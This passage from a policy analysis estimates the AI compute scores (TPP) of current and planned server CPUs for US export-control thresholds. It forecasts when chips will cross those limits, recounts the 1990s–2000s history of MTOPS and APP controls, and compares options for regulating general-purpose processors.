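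XPU.pub expects the slow design. It puts the extra area for ACE at 3%, assumes that designers may reuse the vector multipliers, and argues that a large multiplier array would gain little because software has to move results out of the tile row by row. That last argument seems weak for language models. To multiply matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, the core runs 1,024 ACE instructions on the same tile before it moves anything out. The 16 row transfers at the end take little time by comparison, so a faster array would give a worthwhile speedup. AMD may still not want to use the extra area for it.

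Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave no core count for Florence, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reveals CPU architecture roadmap through 2028, following Zen 6 'Venice' launch*. According to a leak reported by Notebookcheck, Florence will have 288 cores and launch around the end of 2028. At an assumed 2.5 gigahertz, such a chip would have a TPP of about 1,500 if ACE runs no faster than two vector units, and about 11,800 if it matches AMX. To reach a TPP of 4,800, each core would need about 830 INT8 operations per cycle, or about 40% of AMX's rate.

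### Arm server CPUs, Vera and MONAKA

Arm's SME also lets chip designers choose the speed, as does its second version, SME2, which adds instructions that work on several vectors at once. An SME engine with 512-bit vectors that starts one INT8 outer product per cycle performs 2,048 operations per cycle, the same as an AMX core. But according to XPU.pub, Arm designs share matrix hardware among several cores, so the formula has to use the number of engines, not cores. If four cores share one such engine, a chip at 3.0 gigahertz needs about 392 cores to reach 4,800, compared with 98 if every core has its own engine.

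Nvidia's newest CPU, Vera, has 88 cores and a rated power of 450 watts, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), which compares it with AMD's own chips. If its vector units are as fast as AVX-512 and it runs at 3.0 gigahertz, its TPP is about 540. Vera would have to be three times as fast to reach even 1,600. Nvidia sells Vera mainly alongside its GPUs and has little reason to make the CPU compete with them. TrendForce's *AMD Unveils Next-Gen CPU Roadmap* (2026) names a successor, Rosa, which Nvidia designed for AI agents.

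Fujitsu plans to release MONAKA, a 144-core Arm processor, in 2027. It has vector units but no SME, so its TPP is probably around 900. Fujitsu intends its successor, MONAKA-X, for a supercomputer due around 2030 that will also contain Nvidia GPUs. If MONAKA-X kept 144 cores and each had a matrix engine as fast as AMX, its TPP would be about 7,100 at 3.0 gigahertz. This figure is hypothetical and mainly shows how much TPP depends on the matrix engine.

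### Chinese server CPUs

The LX2 processor in the LineShine supercomputer is the best evidence of what a Chinese CPU with SME can do. Its 16-bit peak of 241 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of about 3,860. The chip has 304 cores, but each is only about a quarter as fast as a 6980P core in 16-bit arithmetic. A successor would need to be about 25% faster to pass 4,800, and one new generation could easily provide that through more cores, a higher clock or a faster engine.

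Huawei said in 2025 that it would release a 192-core Kunpeng 950 in late 2026. If its cores matched those of the LX2, which is only a guess, its TPP would be about 2,400. RISC-V server CPUs are even harder to forecast, because Chinese designers can add their own matrix instructions and choose how fast they run.

Crossing a limit has less legal effect for these Chinese-designed chips than for a Xeon. Foreign foundries must apply a presumption to advanced chips from Chinese designers, who already seem unable to overcome it, whatever the chip's TPP. A chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer is not exported.

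### Estimates for announced and recent chips

| Processor | Status in December 2026 | Cores and clock used | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6970E+ | Launched | 192 at 3.0 GHz | 590 (estimate) |
| Nvidia Vera | Launched | 88 at 3.0 GHz (assumed clock) | 540 (estimate) |
| AMD EPYC 9996 | First systems due in the fourth quarter | 256 at 3.7 GHz (assumed clock) | 1,950 (estimate) |
| LX2 | In use in LineShine | 304, from published peak speed | 3,860 |
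| Fujitsu MONAKA | Planned for 2027 | 144 at 3.0 GHz (assumed clock) | 900 (estimate) |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | Planned for 2027 | 256 at 2.0 GHz (assumed clock) | 8,400 (estimate) |
| AMD Florence | Planned for 2028 | 288 at 2.5 GHz (leak and assumption) | 1,500 to 11,800 (estimate) |
| Tachyum Prodigy | No launch date on the specification page | 448 at 5.5 GHz | 320,000 (designer's claim) |

The Prodigy figure is based on Tachyum's claim of 80 petaflops in a 4-bit format, and would be half as large if that claim assumes sparse matrices. If the claim is accurate, each core does about eight times as much work per cycle as an AMX core, at a much higher clock speed and with little more than a third of the power. Forecasts should not rely on the figure until someone outside the company has tested a chip.

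### What could slow the trend

Some of the fastest-growing demand is for CPUs with many small cores to run the tools that AI agents call. AMD's slides describe the ideal chip for this job as the one with the most cores per watt. Running these tools makes little use of a matrix engine. Intel lists the Xeon 6970E+ with 192 efficiency cores and only AVX2, and its TPP at all-core turbo is less than a tenth of the 6980P's. At 3.0 gigahertz, a chip would need more than 520 such cores to reach a TPP of 1,600. When buyers choose these chips, the installed base's matrix throughput grows more slowly, although the flagships keep getting faster. ACE could reverse this for AMD if every variant of Zen 7 includes it, which HWCooling considers possible.

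Power is a tighter constraint on real speed than on TPP. The EPYC 9996 has about 2.3 watts per core, compared with the 6980P's 3.9, so a 256-core chip with AMX will probably have to slow down considerably when all its matrix engines are running. Power would prevent a crossing only if it forced Intel to advertise much lower clocks. That might happen with a 512-core chip, which at 2.0 gigahertz would have a TPP of about 16,800, well below 21,000.

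AI work could also move to accelerators. Intel presented Diamond Rapids together with Crescent Island, a 350-watt inference GPU that has up to 480 gigabytes of memory and fits into ordinary air-cooled servers. If customers buy such cards, Intel has less reason to enlarge AMX. But an accelerator in the same package as the CPU would raise the product's TPP, because BIS adds up the performance of all processing units on an integrated circuit. The product could then cross every limit even if its CPU cores lost their matrix engines.

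### Why performance density rarely matters

The largest AMX chips are moving past 4,800, where density no longer counts, so a big cache will not keep them out.

Most CPUs with a TPP below 4,800 are far from the two higher density limits because so much of their area does no AI arithmetic. The EPYC 9996 is an extreme case, with eight compute dies and two input/output dies according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. At a TPP of 1,950, the chip would reach a density of 3.2 only if its ten dies averaged 61 square millimetres or less, which is implausibly small for dies that have to serve 16 memory channels.

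Stacking can lower the density further. ServeTheHome reports that Diamond Rapids places 16 core chiplets on top of four base tiles that hold the last-level cache, with two more tiles for memory and input/output. If the base tiles count as logic dies, their area is added to that of the chiplets above them, even though both occupy the same part of the package.

Density can still decide the outcome for chips between 2,400 and 4,800, where the density limit is only 1.6. The 6980P at base clock is close to that limit. Diamond Rapids models with fewer cores could also fall into the 2,400 to 4,800 range, particularly if Intel makes them by switching off cores, which leaves the silicon area unchanged.

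### Forecasts

At all-core turbo, Xeons passed a TPP of 1,600 and 2,400 in 2023 and 4,800 in 2024, so the forecasts below concern crossings that haven't happened yet. The percentages are judgements and are for TPP alone, so they don't depend on density or on whether BIS applies 3A090 to CPUs.

The greatest risk to the 4,800 forecast is delay, since Intel had originally planned Diamond Rapids for 2026. The AMD forecast also allows for delay, by adding a year to the planned launch date. The forecast for 1,600 is less certain than the EPYC 9996's specifications suggest, because AMD may never publish an all-core clock for the chip.

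| TPP limit | Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | By the end of 2027, a server CPU without a matrix engine reaches it at an advertised all-core clock | 70% | No such CPU has an advertised all-core clock high enough by then (3.05 GHz for 256 cores with AVX-512) |
| 2,400 | By the end of 2029, an AMD server CPU reaches it | 80% | AMD has shipped no CPU with ACE, or its ACE cores are barely faster than vector units (about 400 INT8 operations per cycle or fewer on a 288-core chip at 2.5 GHz) |
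| 4,800 | By the end of June 2028, a server CPU on general sale reaches it at its base clock | 85% | Diamond Rapids is still not on sale, or its models all have too few AMX cores for their base clock (146 or fewer at 2.0 GHz), and no other CPU has crossed |
| 21,000 | No server CPU on general sale reaches it at all-core turbo before the end of 2028 | 65% | Intel sells a 512-core chip with today's AMX, or a 256-core chip with twice the AMX rate, at an all-core turbo of 2.51 GHz or more |

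## Choosing a rule for general-purpose processors

The United States has regulated ordinary processors before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to send fast computers and microprocessors to many countries, and the government kept raising the speed threshold as commercial chips reached it. In 2003 it stopped requiring licences for most microprocessors but kept a control on sales to foreign militaries, which is still in force. BIS now faces a similar decision about server CPUs with matrix engines, and it could easily repeat some of the old mistakes.

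### Composite theoretical performance

The old limits used a measure called composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency now called BIS, gives the method. The exporter first worked out a rate for each arithmetic unit in the machine. For a unit that handled only whole numbers, the formula was:

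Rate = 1 ÷ (3 × time for one addition, in microseconds)

The exporter then multiplied the rate by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each number, and combined the results for all the units:

Adjustment = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

A unit that adds two 32-bit numbers every nanosecond has a rate of about 333. Multiplying that rate by an adjustment of two-thirds gives a score of about 222 MTOPS (own calculation).

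Like total processing performance (TPP), MTOPS measured theoretical arithmetic speed and adjusted for word length, but it gave much more weight to operations on short numbers. An 8-bit operation counted about 42% as much as a 64-bit one under MTOPS, compared with an eighth as much under TPP. This became a problem when ordinary processors gained instructions that process short numbers quickly for video and sound.

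### Limits that ordinary chips kept overtaking

| Date | Controlled product | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Supercomputers | 195 | 1,500 |
| June 2000 | General-purpose microprocessors | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| August 2000 | Computers for countries such as China and Russia | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | Computers for countries such as China and Russia | 85,000 | 190,000 |
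| March 2002 | General-purpose microprocessors for civilian customers | 6,500 | 12,000 |

The limits on microprocessors went out of date within months. The Department of Commerce's *Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department* (2000) reports the June 2000 increase. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the fastest mass-market microprocessor already scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS that August, and a chip with 6,100 was due in the autumn. In March 2002, a rule in the Federal Register created an exception for chips of up to 12,000 MTOPS, so that civilian customers in countries such as China could receive them without an individual licence.

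The level at which a civilian sale needed an individual licence therefore rose 3.4-fold in 21 months. The TPP of Intel's top Xeon grew at a similar pace, rising 2.4-fold at all-core turbo between January 2023 and September 2024 (own arithmetic).

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions of the limit for whole computers since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase. The government tended to set each limit just above what the industry expected to sell. The 28,000 MTOPS limit put into force in the Federal Register (2000) was slightly higher than the 26,000 expected from a common type of eight-processor machine. This made the limit practical, but the limit had little to do with what a foreign military could do with such a computer. GAO found that the president's report justifying the increase covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses at or below the new level.

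Relying on industry forecasts also led to errors. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from an industry coalition. The government expected ten companies to be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was producing one, and some of the others had no plans to do so. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly, but the department had not done the formal study of foreign supply that its regulations provide for.

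### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A larger problem was that buyers could link slow, uncontrolled computers into a fast one. By 2000, clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for China. GAO concluded that this made controls on individual machines ineffective. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

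Clusters had weaknesses too. The laboratory estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers, though linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Running a cluster took a lot of skilled labour. Some programs, including some used in battle that need answers quickly, could not be divided among separate machines.

US departments disagreed about how much clustering mattered. In 2002, the State Department told GAO that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster does not match a stand-alone supercomputer. Both could be right, since how well a cluster performs against a supercomputer depends on the program.

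### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS as the measure for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT). To calculate APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed on 64-bit floating-point numbers, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors here are the specialised processors in some supercomputers, which work on very long rows of numbers. A Xeon doesn't qualify because its vector registers are too short.

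The agency gave two main reasons for the change. MTOPS rated cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific computing performance of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two.

The new limit of 0.75 WT took account of what China could already build, as shown by the Chinese clusters of ordinary processors on the TOP500 list. BIS expected 90% fewer licence applications over the next six months, which meant only six fewer, because the control by then affected hardly anyone.

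Language models run mainly on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so TPP has to count the operations on short numbers that BIS stopped counting in 2006. APP does not count AMX, Intel's matrix engine, because AMX does not process 64-bit numbers. A Xeon 6980P at its base clock has an APP of about 2.5 WT whether AMX is on or off (own arithmetic), more than three times the 2006 limit for an entire computer. BIS has raised that limit many times since.

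Intel and AMD still publish their processors' APP and GFLOPS (billions of floating-point operations a second), because exporters need these figures for the older controls. The two companies could easily add TPP to these lists, along with the clock speed used to calculate it.

### Section 744.17

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003) removed the licence requirement for exporting most microprocessors to most destinations. It followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on goods with military uses. The agency noted that companies sold these chips in very large volumes through many channels, and that it had to keep adjusting the limits to avoid wasting resources on mass-market products.

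The same rule created section 744.17 of the export regulations, which controls processors by customer and purpose. The eCFR's current text, *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, covers microprocessors that reach 5 GFLOPS and can work on numbers of at least 32 bits. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chip is for a military use or a military user in a D:1 country such as China. BIS can also tell an exporter that exports to a particular customer require a licence. The agency presumes that it will deny applications. The only exception to the licence requirement is for the US government and cooperating governments.

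The section's speed limit, 5 GFLOPS since at least 2014, hardly matters any more because practically every server CPU exceeds it. A single core of the 6980P reaches about 64 GFLOPS at 2.0 gigahertz, 13 times the limit (own arithmetic). The limit has not caused the trouble that outdated MTOPS limits did, because ordinary customers don't need a licence.

Section 744.17 applies to the 6980P even if Intel is right to list it under the mass-market encryption code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) extended the section to chips with that code, to the software and technology for developing or producing them, and to transfers within a country.

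The definition of a military user is broad and includes armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies, and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. Military use is defined more narrowly as building the chip into a weapon or other military item, or into equipment designed to make or operate one. A Chinese company that trains or runs a commercial language model is covered only if it also has a military role.

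### Where the old record fits and where it does not

Single-chip limits have the same weakness as the old limits on single computers, because a buyer who can't get the flagship 6980P can order more of the smaller chips. About four average AMX Xeons match its peak AI speed. At an assumed all-core turbo of 3.0 gigahertz, an average chip has a TPP of about 1,970, which puts it outside 3A090 unless its dies total 614 square millimetres or less (own arithmetic).

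TPP also shares a problem with MTOPS, an earlier theoretical measure. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry experts found that real performance could differ by a factor of two from the MTOPS figure. GAO criticised MTOPS for ignoring memory speed and the connections between processors, which TPP ignores as well.

The comparison with 2000 doesn't hold for cost, though. Back then, a cluster of ordinary computers could do many of a supercomputer's jobs for less money. Today, enough Xeons to match an accelerator at running a small model cost several times as much as the accelerator, and CPUs are falling further behind. BIS loosened the old controls partly because ordinary machines had caught up with the controlled ones, and that reason doesn't apply to accelerators.

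A CPU maker can also now remove much of the controlled performance and still have a useful product. A Xeon without its matrix engine still runs databases and websites at full speed. In 2000, a microprocessor scored high in MTOPS because it was fast at everything, so a slower export version would have been a worse computer.

### Exempting CPUs

BIS could add a sentence to 3A090 stating that it doesn't cover CPUs. Congress seems to lean this way, since the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves out CPUs. Intel already assumes the same result by using a mass-market code for the 6980P. SIA, the industry's trade association, took no position on 3A090 in its 2025 comment.

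CSET expects an exemption to give China more chips for running AI models, and indirectly more accelerators for developing them. If China buys 27% of all AMX Xeons, matching its share of Intel's 2023 revenue, it gets about 2.9 million a year at the latest quarterly rate. On the Llama 3.1 8B test, these would match about 83,000 H100s if they ran nothing else, or about 17,000 after the discounts for busy servers, memory and software (own arithmetic). Both figures overstate what an exemption would add, because China can buy most AMX Xeon models without a licence under any reading of the rule.

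An exemption would protect sales and give Chinese customers less reason to switch to domestic chips, but it would not stop China from developing its own CPUs. The LX2 already has matrix engines, and Chinese companies have many other reasons to distrust American suppliers.

Defining a CPU would be the hard part. When advisers to the Commerce Department considered counting processors instead of MTOPS in 2000, they found that the industry could not agree on what a processor was. A designer could put a large accelerator and a few ordinary cores in one package and call it a general-purpose processor. An exemption without an upper limit would encourage designers to do this.

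### Keeping CPUs under the AI chip limits

If BIS keeps CPUs in 3A090, CSET wants it to specify how to calculate their speed, including which clock to use. This would settle whether the 6980P needs a full licence for China. BIS could choose all-core turbo because makers advertise it, or require makers to publish the highest clock at which all matrix engines can run together. The second option would rate CPUs more fairly, but BIS would need a way to check the figure.

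CPU makers would probably respond by making special versions for China. CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable vector or matrix units, as Intel did with a vector extension on Alder Lake. Nvidia has already designed AI chips to comply with the controls, including the A800, H800 and H20, and Intel has made Chinese versions of its Gaudi accelerators and data centre GPUs.

Removing AMX from a Xeon would reduce its AI capacity much less than the drop in its TPP suggests. The chip would generate an answer for one user about as fast as before, though bulk work would slow down more. In Lenovo's MLPerf test, a server with two Xeon 6787Ps performed about 97 trillion operations a second with AMX. Its vector units alone peak at about 141 trillion in INT8. If software could use 30 to 50% of that peak, the server would keep between 44 and 73% of its speed without AMX (our calculation, assuming the test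 ran in INT8). This rule could therefore force makers to redesign their chips and still leave China with a chip that runs small models reasonably well.

How the maker disables the unit would also matter, since a determined owner might be able to reverse a change in microcode. One idea in GAO's 2000 report was to rate a computer by the highest speed its owner could reach by upgrading it, so a machine sold with one processor and three empty sockets would count as having four processors. By the same logic, a Xeon with AMX disabled only in microcode would keep its full TPP.

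CSET worries that keeping CPUs under the rule would push revenue towards Chinese designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. Even a rule covering only the fastest CPUs could shift revenue, because customers might fear that BIS would restrict cheaper models next. That seems plausible given how often BIS has changed its chip rules, but CSET doesn't estimate how much revenue would move. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, who work on the subject at CSET, also consult for a law firm on semiconductor policy.

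Enforcement would also need work at the foundries. CSET recommends giving them a warning sign that doesn't depend on high-bandwidth memory, and the January 2025 presumption largely does this. Guidance on clock speeds would help foundries as much as dealers, because foundries still rely on the designer's statement of a chip's TPP.

CSET also suggests controls on the designs that go into a CPU. Most AI chips have their own instruction set, while CPU designers almost always license an instruction set or ready-made cores from Intel, AMD, Arm or a RISC-V supplier. If a Chinese company can license a core with a fast matrix engine, limits on finished chips are less effective. Section 744.17 already covers development technology for military purposes, and BIS could write a similar rule for AI.

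This would probably work better for complete core designs than for instruction sets. A core design contains years of engineering that a buyer would otherwise have to repeat. An instruction set is mostly a public specification, and the LX2, already in use in China, has a matrix engine based on Arm's. RISC-V is an open standard, so refusing a licence would not stop anyone from using it.

### Setting a separate limit for CPUs

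BIS could also set a separate limit for CPUs. If that limit were just a higher TPP, BIS would soon have to raise it. A limit of 10,000, for example, would not cover the 6980P, but Intel's 256-core Diamond Rapids would exceed it in 2027 if its all-core turbo is above 2.4 gigahertz (own arithmetic, assuming today's AMX rate).

Adding a test of memory bandwidth would make the limit last longer. A US defence official suggested something similar in 2000 to separate ordinary computers from specialised supercomputers, and BIS now uses total memory bandwidth in its licensing policy for China. Suppose the rule covered only CPUs with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a bandwidth of at least 3,000 gigabytes a second. (These numbers are an illustration, not a proposal from any of the organisations named here.)

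| Processor | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 6,711 | 845 | No |
| LX2 | 3,860 | about 4,000 | Yes, if US rules applied to it |
| H100, for comparison | about 15,840 | 3,350 | Would meet both tests, but is not a CPU |

A CPU with sixteen channels of memory at 12,800 million transfers a second would reach about 1,640 gigabytes a second (own arithmetic), well below the limit. Ordinary server CPUs would therefore stay below the limit for some years, however many matrix engines they gained. A CPU that reached it would almost certainly need high-bandwidth memory, so the warning sign that CSET criticised would work for the CPUs the rule covered.

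For now, this would affect China's inference capacity and makers' sales in much the same way as an exemption would. Dealers could classify most CPUs from the datasheet without checking clock speeds or die areas. This would also prevent designers from avoiding the rule by adding a few CPU cores to an accelerator, since that product would normally need fast memory to be useful.

A bandwidth test would be a poor choice if BIS wanted to limit inference on ordinary servers, because buyers could still combine many uncovered Xeons or run a small model on a single one. The current limits don't prevent this either.

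### Controlling the end use

A rule like section 744.17 would restrict certain customers or purposes rather than the processor itself. BIS could, for example, require a licence when an exporter knows that a Chinese company will use a shipment of CPUs to train a very large model. Sales to banks, shops and hospitals would continue, so makers would lose little revenue. Chinese companies might still worry about being cut off without warning, because BIS can extend the restriction to another customer by notifying the exporter directly, even by phone if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days.

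An end-use rule is weak because the exporter often doesn't know how a customer will use a processor. GAO reported in 2002 that the United States could not monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the high-performance computers it exported. Checking is harder when the same CPUs do ordinary work during the day and run a language model at night. Many processors also reach their final owners through distributors rather than directly from the chipmaker. The rule would mostly catch customers with a known military connection, large projects that attract attention, and careless buyers.

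It would do very little about commercial inference. If a Chinese company runs chatbots on its existing servers, its supplier sees no sign of it. A rule covering all AI use would be impossible to follow, because so much ordinary software now includes some AI.

### Relying on data-centre rules

The 12 million TPP limit in section 744.24 addresses the aggregation problem GAO identified, because it applies to the combined compute a customer can use. But BIS would probably have to add CPUs to that total separately, and including all of them would cover many ordinary businesses.

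A more selective version could count CPUs only in large groups joined by the very fast network links that training needs. Officials told GAO in 2000 that controlling exports of networking equipment would be extremely difficult because factories worldwide made it. A data centre rule avoids that problem because operators only have to report or count the equipment they use, wherever they bought it.

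This option would have little effect on China's inference capacity, because servers can run small models without fast links between them. It would also miss data centres inside China that use Chinese or unrestricted CPUs. The costs would fall mainly on cloud companies, and only on those with unusually large CPU clusters, so chipmakers would lose few sales and their Chinese customers would have little new reason to switch suppliers. The option looks more realistic to enforce than an end-use control, because the operator knows how it has connected its machines.

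### Weighing the options

| Option | China's inference capacity | Makers' revenue | Chinese CPU design | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt CPUs | Slightly higher, through the largest Xeons | Protected | Least extra demand | Simple, but needs a tight definition of a CPU |
| Keep CPUs in, with guidance on clocks | Slightly lower | Some loss, which export versions would reduce | Most extra demand | Every large model needs a classification |
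| Separate limit with a bandwidth test | Same as an exemption for now | Almost fully protected | Little extra demand | Datasheets settle most cases |
| End-use control | Lower only for customers the exporter knows about | Small loss | Some, if customers fear sudden cut-offs | Depends on what exporters know |
| Data-centre rule for linked CPUs | Almost unchanged | Small loss, mainly for cloud companies | Little extra demand | Operators can count clusters but not scattered inference |

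A separate limit with a bandwidth test, together with section 744.17 for military customers, seems the best choice. The limit would let BIS concentrate on the few CPUs that resemble accelerators and end the uncertainty over ordinary Xeons. Adding large linked clusters to the data-centre rule also makes sense, but it is less urgent because no CPU-only training run is known to have come near the size that worries regulators.

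The case for keeping CPUs in 3A090 is stronger if BIS wants to deny China even small amounts of inference capacity. But BIS would then have to lower the limits until they covered average Xeons, and handle licences for millions of ordinary servers. It abandoned much the same task in 2003. Until BIS decides on a rule, guidance on clock speeds would take little effort and be useful, because exporters have to classify these chips anyway.

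Any limit will need regular review. The experts who examined MTOPS in 1997 recommended reconsidering every such measure at least every two years. For a rule written in early 2027, the first review would be due by early 2029, shortly after AMD plans to release its first server CPUs with matrix engines.
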